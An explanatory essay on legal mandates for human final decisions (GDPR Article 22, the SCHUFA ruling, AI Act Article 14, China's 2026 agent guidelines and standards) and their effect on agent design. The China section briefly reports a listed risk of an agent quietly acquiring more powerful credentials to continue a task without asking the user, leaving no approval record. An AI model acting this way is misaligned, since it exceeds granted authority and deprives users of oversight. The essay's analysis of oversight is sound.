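# Legal requirements for a human final decision, and how they shape the design of AI agents

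## What laws mean by a human final decision

Laws in many countries require a person to make, approve or be able to change certain decisions. Such a rule is a mandate for a human decision, or a mandate for short. Some mandates have nothing to do with computers, such as the old and common statutes that let one named official grant or refuse a licence. Others address automation directly. European data protection law restricts decisions that machines make alone, California allows only clinicians to make certain decisions to refuse medical care, and Chinese guidelines leave final decisions to the users of AI agents.

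An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as sending messages, filing forms or making payments. Definitions vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, covers any compound software system that contains an AI model and takes actions in an environment. The Chinese guidelines, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Because this definition includes decision-making, a mandate has to specify which decisions a person must still control.

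### The clerk who presses "approve"

Suppose an agent in a public benefits office reads an application, gathers the applicant's records from other databases, recommends refusal and drafts the letter. A clerk sees the recommendation and the draft on a screen and presses "approve", and the letter goes out. Who made the decision, the clerk or the agent?

The US Internal Revenue Service is piloting an AI agent in a similar arrangement. An official told a technology summit on 13 November 2026 that the agent is for the later stages of possible fraud cases, after other software has flagged and sorted suspicious tax returns. *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note from Contestability, describes a division of labour in which the agent builds the case and a person decides.

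One answer is that the clerk decided, because the clerk pressed the button that turned an open application into a refusal. That was the final decision, meaning the act after which an outcome takes effect unless someone appeals or reverses it. But the agent chose which records to fetch and which facts to put on the screen, and it wrote the reasons. The case record shows "approve" whether the clerk checked the file for an hour or glanced at it for two seconds.

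An Australian tax dispute shows how much can depend on an official's thinking. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man who owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered some information into a template for bulk letters. This generated a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest, and the letter was sent before the officer had read it. The man paid, but the office later refused to waive more than a small part of the interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive the rest.

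Two of the three judges agreed with the office. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, they held that a valid decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter was a manifestation, but nobody had reached a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that a person can make a decision "without any explicit mental engagement" and can make one that differs from what they intended.

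The trial judge had also used a test of finality, which Australian courts apply to work out which decisions they may review. The decision must be "final or operative and determinative", and a step towards it ordinarily does not qualify. By that test, the agent's recommendation is a step, and the clerk makes the decision by pressing the button. But all three appeal judges thought such tests were little help in determining whether anyone had made a decision at all.

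The clerk's position differs from the tax officer's in a way that probably matters. The officer never meant to waive the interest and wrongly believed he had no authority to do so. The clerk knows that the letter is a refusal and means it to go out, and under the majority's test that minimal intention may be enough for a decision. Still, requiring real thought from officials can hurt citizens, because an agency can then disown a letter that an official sent without thinking. In the tax case, the citizen who had relied on the letter lost.

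### In the loop and on the loop

People who design and regulate these systems usually describe the clerk's position in relation to a loop. A human in the loop must act before anything takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system run by itself and can step in. Some sources, including *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), add a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

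The vocabulary is muddled, partly because it comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person has to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. The user of an AI agent now tends to take on all three roles at once, while also doing their own work.

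In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the person's causal role instead of by the spatial metaphor. Their test is what happens if the person does nothing. If no outcome can then take effect, the person's involvement is constitutive, and the person is in the loop. If the outcome takes effect anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it, the involvement is corrective, and the person is on the loop.

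This draws a sharp distinction where older scales of automation show only a gradual change. In a well-known ranking that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer that acts if the human approves is at level five, and one that gives the human a limited time to veto is at level six. According to Baum and Laux, the person's role changes in kind between those two levels. If the office changes the clerk's screen so that letters go out at five o'clock unless she objects, her working day may hardly change, but refusals will go out even when she is off sick.

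A clerk whose sign-off is compulsory counts as "in the loop" even if signing has become routine and she never opens a file. This usage is helpful because it separates describing a process from judging its quality. But it also means that an office can truthfully promise a "human in the loop" while telling the applicant almost nothing about how carefully anyone looked.

The answer also depends on the process in question. The letter cannot go out without the clerk's approval, but the agent gathers records without it. She can correct the agent's choice of records only if the screen shows what it fetched and lets her send it back for more. If the agent missed a medical certificate, it shaped the refusal during a step that did not require her approval.

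Corrective involvement also varies in timing. A supervisor might watch the letters as they leave and stop a bad one. She might instead audit last week's letters and adjust the agent, which helps future applicants but not those already refused. Or she might set limits before the agent starts, such as by forbidding it to recommend refusal while a record is missing. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. The supervisor can change the outcome of the case in hand only in the synchronous mode. A review held every Friday would still be synchronous if the office kept all its letters until then, because the supervisor could act before anything took effect.

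Oversight requires more than being in the right causal position. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in the loop. This seems right conceptually, but how often real reviewers do either job well is an empirical question.

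Whoever builds and configures the agent decides which position the clerk occupies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents on five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the choice of level as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is. The clerk is most like an approver, the fourth level. At the fifth, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. A human can therefore be strictly in the loop when the agent is one step below full autonomy and has done everything except the last act. The paper lists preventing rubber-stamping, where approvers approve without an assessment that could have led to refusal, as an open problem.

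### Five kinds of mandate

Legislators have not written their rules in the language of loops. The mandates in force or on the way take five main forms.

- A ban on solely automated decisions. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a machine takes alone. This is binding law, with exceptions.
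- A right to human intervention afterwards. Where a company relies on one of those exceptions, because a contract makes the automated decision necessary or the customer has explicitly consented, the customer can demand that a person step in. This is binding too.
- A decision reserved for a named office or profession. In California only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse care as not medically necessary. The rule is binding state law, and its text is in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation.
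- A user's retained final say. The guidelines that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026 leave users with final decision-making power over an agent's autonomous actions, or "ultimate decision-making authority" in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). These are guidance.
- A duty to make a system overseeable. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in its amended text, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The Act is binding law, but this article does not apply yet. The dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under its Annex I.

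These laws fit only loosely into types of loop. Baum and Laux partly sort them this way, reading Article 22 of the GDPR as naturally demanding a gate and Article 14 of the AI Act as demanding a switch. But Article 14 also contains a gate, because nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some policing and border uses. And a bare gate does not satisfy every version of Article 22. Under the United Kingdom's text, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

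The clerk's case comes out differently under each mandate. Under a ban on solely automated decisions, the outcome depends on what she did before she pressed the button. If she read the file and was free to reject the recommendation, a person took part in the decision and the ban does not apply. If she pressed the button as soon as she saw the recommendation, the refusal is arguably still a solely automated decision.

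The clerk's careful reading of the file does not count as human intervention under the GDPR, because the applicant asks for that after learning the outcome. Her reading may even remove the applicant's right to it, since the right covers only decisions that machines make alone. An applicant whose file she did read properly has to find another route of appeal.

Where the law reserves a decision for people with a particular status, careful review by anyone else does not meet the requirement. At a Californian health insurer, for example, a clerk without a licence cannot refuse a request for surgery, however carefully they study the records. A licensed physician can refuse it, but not with a click after two seconds, because the statute also requires the physician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

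The Chinese guidelines protect the user, which here is the office, with the clerk acting for it. The clerk can reject anything the agent proposes, so the office has plausibly kept its final say even if she never rejects anything. The guidelines also give the user a right to know what the agent is doing, so a screen that hid the agent's steps would be a problem. The applicant is not the agent's user, so the guidelines give the applicant no say.

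The AI Act's duty concerns how the system is designed more than how the clerk uses it. If the system counts as high-risk, its developer must enable her to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. The developer must also enable her to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A well-designed screen could meet these requirements even on a day when she approves everything unread, but her diligence cannot make up for a screen that only lets her approve.

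### What the mandates are for

These differences reflect three aims that lawmakers and commentators usually give for wanting a person involved. The first is to catch errors. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after other precautions. The second is to respect the person affected. A lawyer's commentary, Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, ties the European ban to human dignity and to the idea that nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision". The GDPR's right to express one's point of view also serves this aim. The third is to have someone to hold responsible. When a health plan in California refuses care, its written notice to the doctor must give the name of the professional responsible for the refusal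 and a direct telephone number or extension.

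## European law: decisions based solely on automated processing

The European rule against decisions by machine alone dates back to a French statute of 1978, which barred public bodies and companies from judging a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. An EU directive of 1995 extended a version of that rule to every member state, and Article 22 of the GDPR replaced it in May 2018. As of December 2026, Article 22 is still binding in its original wording, although the EU's institutions are negotiating a rewrite. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

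### What the article covers

Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

The GDPR does not define "decision". According to its preamble, the word may include a "measure", and its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human intervention. Profiling, under the GDPR, is the automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Profiling does not trigger Article 22 if no decision follows, so whether the article applies depends largely on when a profile becomes a decision.

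Regulators and courts have refused to read "solely" literally, a reading under which one keystroke by an employee would take a decision outside the article. They look for a person with the authority and competence to change the result, as Dutch judges did in cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Companies still have a reason to put somebody in the process, since a genuine reviewer removes the need for any exception.

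A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an office stops a housing benefit. Refusing a loan changes nobody's rights, because nobody has a right to a loan, but it can affect someone's life just as badly. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" covers such cases, which can involve small sums. The dispute behind the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025 began when a phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

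The article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice treated this as a prohibition in principle, rejecting the reading that a company may go ahead until somebody objects. A company can therefore break the article even if no customer has ever complained.

There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a data controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. It is also lawful if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the decision may not be based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial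 public interest.

The scope of the contract exception depends on the word "necessary". Under the narrow interpretation in guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, automation is not necessary if a company could reach the same goal by less intrusive means. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need a machine to draw up the shortlist. An ordinary lender with a few hundred applications a week would find automation harder to justify, because its staff could read them.

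### A person before the decision, or afterwards

Where no exception applies, a company or office must involve a person before a significant decision about someone takes effect. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the decision may be fully automated at first, and a human has to intervene only if the person affected asks for it. That person may also give their point of view and contest the decision.

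The GDPR does not explain why, but its structure suggests a reason. Under contract or consent, the person has chosen something, such as applying for a card or ticking a box. Most card applicants want a quick approval, and having a clerk review every approval would delay them without helping them, so it makes some sense to reserve human review for applicants who are refused. When an office stops someone's benefit, that person has not chosen anything and may not know that software was involved, so a safeguard they had to request would often go unused.

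This justification is weaker than it looks. People who need a flat or a loan have little choice about whether to consent. And a right that applies only after the decision requires the person affected to discover that a machine made it, ask for a human and then contest the decision, usually without knowing what went wrong. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment helps with this lack of information. The Court held that the person can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and it tied this to their ability to contest the result. Handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

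When a statute authorises the automated decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute and does not itself guarantee human intervention afterwards. Germany's administrative procedure act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and an official would have no discretion or room for judgment. A German authority can therefore automate a calculation, but it needs a person for any decision that involves discretion or judgment.

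### When a score is itself the decision

All this assumes that it is clear who decides, which it was not in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, uses people's records to calculate the probability that they will pay their debts, and sells the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

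The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against the bureau. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself fall under Article 22.

The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision by the bureau if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score in establishing, carrying out or ending a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated profiling. In concluding that such a score affects the person at least significantly, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

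The Court's main reason was that any other answer would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau would merely be preparing it, so it would not need an exception under Article 22 or have to explain its logic to the applicant. The bank might have to explain the logic but usually could not, because it never had the formula, so splitting the work between two companies would keep the applicant from learning the reasoning.

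The Court's reading is probably better than the alternative, which would reward any firm that moved its algorithm into a separate company and kept a clerk to forward the results. Still, one can fairly object that the bank makes the final decision in the ordinary sense, since nothing happens to the applicant until the bank refuses, and the bank is free to lend to someone with a poor score. The judgment also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on the conduct of other companies, which SCHUFA does not control and may not be able to observe.

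The judgment does not specify how strongly a third party must draw on a score for the scoring itself to count as an automated decision. The Court gave no percentage, and "almost all cases" describes the facts before it without setting a minimum. The Court also did not declare SCHUFA's scoring unlawful. It left the German court to decide whether a provision of Germany's data protection act authorised the practice and was itself compatible with EU law.

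In 2025, an Austrian court applied the Court of Justice's reasoning to the Austrian credit bureau KSV1870 and treated its score as an automated decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice had only interpreted the article, on facts that another court had found. The Austrian ruling shows that a court can apply the test to a different bureau with different customers.

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain adequately why its algorithms had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit. The customers had asked for reasons, using rights meant to compensate for the lack of a human decision-maker. No second firm was involved, so the commissioner did not have to decide whether one firm had drawn strongly on another's output. Borrowers in the EU have a separate right to human intervention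 under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023.

### An agent that advises a second firm

Few agents produce a credit score, but many will produce advice for someone else to act on. Suppose a screening firm's agent collects a rental applicant's references, payment history and public records, then sends a leasing company a paragraph that ends in "decline". An employee of the leasing company reads it and sends the applicant a rejection. Has the screening firm made a decision based solely on automated processing?

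The SCHUFA judgment concerned a numerical score, but its reasoning should also apply to a written recommendation, because it rested on how the recipient uses the output. If the leasing company turns away 990 of every 1,000 applicants whom the agent advises against, the screening firm is very probably making the decision. If it turns away 600, the recommendation looks more like one piece of evidence among several. Between those figures, the answer is uncertain. A contract clause stating that the landlord always decides would not help much, since the Court rejected essentially the same defence from SCHUFA.

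Another problem is that the "draws strongly" test measures how much a company relies on the agent, which is only loosely related to how carefully its staff review cases. Two leasing companies might both follow the agent 98% of the time, one because its staff never look at the files and the other because its staff check every file and find that the agent is nearly always right. The second company's refusals are not solely automated, because a person actually made them. But the screening firm's recommendation is arguably still a solely automated decision, because the careful company also draws on it heavily. A court might avoid this problem by holding that a recipient who checks the underlying records draws on those records instead, but the judgment does not discuss this.

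If the leasing company replaces the employee with its own agent, which reads the recommendation and sends the refusal, the company's decision is solely automated regardless of the SCHUFA judgment. The screening firm's decision probably is too, because software instructed to follow advice draws strongly on it. Each firm then needs a legal exception or a person involved in the decision. The leasing company could add an approval step, where the agent stops until someone approves or refuses its next action. This protects the leasing company if the approver properly reviews each case, but it protects the screening firm only if the approver departs from the advice often enough. The screening firm could instead have its own employee review each recommendation before it goes out, which would be legally safer but would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

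The screening firm at the start of the chain will find it harder to rely on an exception. The lease is between the applicant and the landlord, so the firm has no contract of its own with the applicant. Because the article refers to "a contract between the data subject and a data controller", the firm could argue that a contract with another controller, such as the landlord, is enough, but a court could equally find that the screening is not necessary for that contract. Explicit consent is a clearer basis if the applicant is really free to refuse.

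If the applicant demands human intervention from the screening firm, its staff can correct the recommendation but cannot grant the tenancy, and by then the flat may have gone to somebody else. A firm that builds such an agent therefore needs to know what its customers do with the output. It could require them to report how often they depart from the advice, and to delay any refusal until the applicant's time to challenge it has passed.

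### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the AI Act governs how a system is designed, so it would apply in full to a system that had not yet decided anything, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns how someone reached a particular decision about a particular person. Under Article 14, the developer must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

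These duties mostly do not require anyone to approve each outcome. A credit-scoring system that refuses applicants by itself might satisfy both articles if a trained employee monitors it and can override it, but it would still break Article 22 of the GDPR if no exception covered the refusals. Conversely, a lender whose staff carefully decide every case complies with Article 22 even if their software does not show how reliable its scores are, which is the kind of fault Article 14 is meant to prevent. The AI Act's preamble states that classing a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation. Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, so lenders will eventually have to meet both sets of rules.

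They have longer to prepare than legislators first intended. Noerr's *Digital omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* gives the original start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI embedded in products. An amending regulation moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU published it on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN. Until the rules start, a person who wants a human to look at an automated refusal has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

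### The dispute over rewriting Article 22

The GDPR may change as well. The amendment to the AI Act was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. The data protection part, which is still a proposal, would rewrite Article 22.

The Commission wanted to change the form of the rule, so that the article would state when solely automated decisions are allowed instead of setting out a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless" of whether a person could have made the decision instead.

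The change of form makes little logical difference, because "you may do this only if" and "you may not do this unless" permit the same things. It could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a list of permitted cases gives them less clear reason to do so. The Commission's draft also merged the first two paragraphs of the article into one but left the third unchanged. The third paragraph grants human intervention "in the cases referred to in points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2", and paragraph 2 would no longer have contained those points, though nobody seems to have meant to abolish the right.

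The contract clause matters more in practice. Today, an applicant to the lender with a few hundred applications a week can argue that automation was unnecessary because a loan officer could have read the file. If the argument succeeds and the applicant did not explicitly consent, the lender should have involved a person before refusing. Under the Commission's clause, the availability of a loan officer would not count against the lender. The lender could refuse applications automatically and provide a human to applicants who asked for one. The accompanying recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. Judging necessity would then largely mean comparing automated solutions with each other, and no longer with a person.

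The proposal has some merit. An online business can almost never pass a necessity test that depends on whether a clerk could have done the job, since a clerk could do almost anything given enough time. Such a test also gives firms a reason to hire people just to click through decisions. The recital's stated aim is greater legal certainty, but the proposal would achieve it by moving human involvement from before the decision to after it in a large class of everyday cases, which would burden applicants.

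In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported keeping the prohibition in principle, with limited exceptions and clarifications, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. They also asked for a clearer rule on when automation is necessary for a contract.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were sceptical from early on. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) a Council text that appeared to have removed the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22. The Council's later *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, does amend the article, adding wording that the Commission's version lacked, including the phrase "shall have the right not to be subject to a decision".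 It also includes a paragraph on human intervention that refers to the correct provision. This suggests that the governments wanted to keep the article as a right. It is much less clear what they wanted to do about contracts.

Some governments doubted that the text simplified enough. The Council's presidency, which the member states hold in turn, answered them in a note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), by listing well over a dozen simplifications of the GDPR and the cookie rules. The list leaves out Article 22, which covers automated decisions. Perhaps the presidency thought that its version of the article changed little, or perhaps it preferred not to draw attention to a sensitive article.

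The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October 2026 but settled on a mandate on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 179-page text, which the Council circulated as document 14756/26. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had wanted an assessment of the effects first. It also objected to making websites wait four months before repeating a cookie request, because it considered three months enough.

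The mandate's exact wording on Article 22 should come from that document and not from the June draft, because there was another round of negotiation between the two. News coverage concentrated on other topics. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention automated decisions. For anyone designing an agent that concludes or refuses contracts, the important words are those after "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract". If the Commission's "regardless" clause follows them, the Council has accepted the larger of the two changes, whatever it decided about the article's form.

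The mandate is only a negotiating position. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. According to Rudl, Parliament should reach a position in February 2027. In March 2026, national leaders called for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of the year, a deadline this one will miss. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect, companies must follow Article 22 as it has stood since 2018, including the Court's interpretation of it in SCHUFA.

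## China: the user's final say over what an agent does

China's main policy document on agents is mostly concerned with the user who gives the agent its task, whereas Article 22 protects people about whom someone else's software makes a decision. Three authorities issued the document, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, on 8 May 2026: the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Most of its 38 points promote agents, in settings from farms to courtrooms.

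Point 6 of the Opinions, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take autonomously. The user has the right to know about the autonomous decisions and final decision-making power over them, and the agent may not exceed what the user authorised. The Opinions do not assign particular decisions to these groups.

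### Buying a kettle

Suppose a user tells the agent on their phone to buy an electric kettle for under 200 yuan. The agent searches several shopping apps, chooses a kettle, places the order and pays. Phones that can do this kind of task are reaching the market. The nubia NaviX Ultra, which has a built-in agent, received its network licence on 1 September 2026, according to *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026), a report on a legal seminar at Fudan University.

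Searching is presumably an autonomous decision, since users would not want to approve every query. Choosing among the results probably is too, although it affects what the user ends up with more than any other step. If the agent compares forty kettles and shows one, the user can accept or reject that kettle but knows nothing about the other thirty-nine. The right to know would help if it covered the rejected kettles and the reasons for rejecting them, but point 6 does not specify this.

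Ordering is harder to classify. Because the user said "buy", a company could treat the whole errand as one authorised decision. It could also treat the instruction as permission only to search, and make the agent ask again before it orders. Both designs fit the wording of point 6. Payment can also be handled either way. A cautious company would reserve it for the user, while a less cautious one would treat the original instruction as covering it.

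The difference matters because the user may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. 冀 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, argues by analogy with the Civil Code's rules on agency, under which acts within an agent's authority bind the person who gave it. If a user asks for a window seat on tomorrow morning's flight from Beijing to Hangzhou and the AI agent books one, the booking is the user's own act. 冀 concedes that a blanket authorisation given once may not match the particular task, and that the parties may then struggle to establish what the user agreed to. An instruction such as "Buy a kettle for under 200 yuan" is fairly clear, but "Keep the kitchen stocked" is a standing authorisation, meaning one permission for a whole class of later actions, and could cover almost any kitchen purchase.

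### Approve, stop or undo

A final say over an autonomous act could mean that the user approves it beforehand, can stop it while it is happening, or can undo it afterwards.

The user's final say over autonomous decisions seems to be a power to stop or undo them, rather than to approve them in advance. If the user had to approve every autonomous act, those acts would be decisions needing authorisation, and there would be no reason for point 6 to list autonomous decisions separately. Elsewhere the Opinions call for tools for "discovering, intervening in, blocking, and recovering from" an agent's non-compliant behaviour, which also supports this reading. On this reading, the user is on the loop for autonomous acts, which take effect unless the user steps in.

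The power to stop an agent is only useful if the user knows what it is doing and has time to react. An agent can go from choosing a kettle to paying for it in seconds, while the phone is in the user's pocket. Some agents may also take steps that the user cannot see. In November 2026 the China Academy of Industrial Internet published a list of ten risks from agents. One is that an agent finds and uses more powerful credentials to continue a task without asking the user. This leaves no approval record but can trigger deletions, according to *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily Online article reposted by 东方财富网.

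The user can undo the purchase of the kettle fairly easily, because Chinese consumer law lets people return most online purchases within seven days without giving a reason, though they normally pay the postage. The law makes an exception for fresh food and custom-made goods, such as a personalised birthday cake. The right of return binds the seller, whereas point 6 concerns the relationship between the user and the agent. If the agent stayed within its authority and no right of return applies, the seller can probably hold the user to the purchase, whatever final say the user has over the agent.

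A user cannot undo the reading of a message or the permanent deletion of a photograph. If the user also had no chance to stop the agent, they had no final say over the act. It is therefore sensible to keep irreversible acts with serious consequences out of the autonomous group. Point 6 does not state this, but it is hard to see how else the user could keep the final decision over them.

A company might reply that the user already had the final say when they switched the agent on and set a spending limit. This seems reasonable for a 30-yuan purchase, and it spares the user a pointless prompt. If the same argument covered the user's savings, the user's "final" decision would be little more than the initial permission.

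Lawyers at the Fudan seminar proposed roughly this division of work, 宁 reports. One practitioner would let the agent book tickets and search for information, but would return decisions about assets or legal identity to the user or require a separate confirmation for them. A scholar from Renmin University suggested treating what an agent communicates on instruction as the user's own declaration, possibly with an exception for public safety and for major personal or property interests. A Fudan professor objected that people disagree widely about what counts as "major", and that a vague exception would make transactions less secure. This is a real difficulty, because a seller needs to know whether a sale is valid before sending the goods, and cannot tell how much the money matters to the buyer.

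### What the industry standards require

A voluntary standard had set some of these boundaries seven months before the Opinions. *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), which the China Software Industry Association published in October 2025, sets security requirements for the actions of agents that work with other companies' apps on phones, computers and wearable devices.

Under this standard, an agent must not carry out operations that affect the user's property or personal safety. An appendix gives examples, including payments, transfers, share trading, electronic signatures, permanent deletion and unlocking a front door. It also lists payments without a password, because otherwise an order could result in a payment with no further action by the user.

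Orders without payment are on a separate list of sensitive operations, along with taxi bookings, emails and learning which shops the user prefers. When the agent performs these by operating another app, it must show a reminder and let the user stop it at any time. So the agent could choose the kettle and place the order, and the user would pay. A reminder is weaker than an approval step, because the order can go through if the user ignores the reminder, but an unpaid order does little harm. The agent would also have to hand over to the user if the shop asked the buyer to accept new terms, because consenting on the user's behalf is on the prohibited list.

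The standard also requires agents to keep a record of instructions and operations that the user can look through, and to let the user change a task, end it or take it over. Developers must limit how often the agent notifies people, so that it does not bother them. This limit conflicts slightly with the long list of sensitive operations, because reminding the user before every email, booking and change of room temperature would be very annoying.

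The association's standard is also in some tension with the Opinions, which promote agents for online shopping and bill payment and call for research into compliant payments between agents. Barring agents from making payments limits their usefulness for paying bills. A company that wants to offer automatic payment can decline to adopt the standard.

The Opinions encourage companies to write such rules for themselves. In November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Ant and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline pact on agents that covers trust and the infrastructure connecting agents, according to *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) in the Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

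The industry ministry has more leverage, because phones need its licence to connect to the network. A notice it published on 6 November 2026 requires phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents to pass agent checks as part of network-access testing. Manufacturers must also report major changes to a device and have it tested again (每日经济新闻, *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, 2026). The notice covers permissions, users' rights and the execution of tasks (周, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, Xinhua, 2026). The tests could make user confirmation a condition of selling a phone in China, but only if the technical standards behind them include it.

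### Guidance without a start date

The Opinions are guidance. They contain no start date or penalties, and much of the text instructs officials to study, explore or improve something. Point 5 calls for faster research into "policies, regulations, and ethical standards" for agents, which suggests that the Opinions are not meant to be the regulation. The closing part tells the authorities to refine supporting policies and monitor progress.

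In the *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, an official told the press that the Opinions were a concrete measure for carrying out the "AI+" initiative, a State Council programme to spread AI through the economy. One of its targets is for use of agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027. Asked about requirements, the official said that work on permissions and behavioural control would guide product development.

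Other provisions may still bind a company whose agent ignores its user. Under the Opinions, agents in sensitive sectors would be subject to filing, testing and recalls, based on existing laws and standards, while everyday uses such as office work would rely more on self-assessment and platform rules. A bank's agent would therefore face more scrutiny than a shopping agent, although a shopping agent that can make payments is close to being a financial product.

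Some secondary accounts claim that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026. This is almost certainly a confusion with the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which regulate AI that imitates human interaction, such as companion chatbots. Those measures took effect on that day, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms. The law firm Latham & Watkins names the five authorities that issued the measures, which include the three that issued the Opinions.

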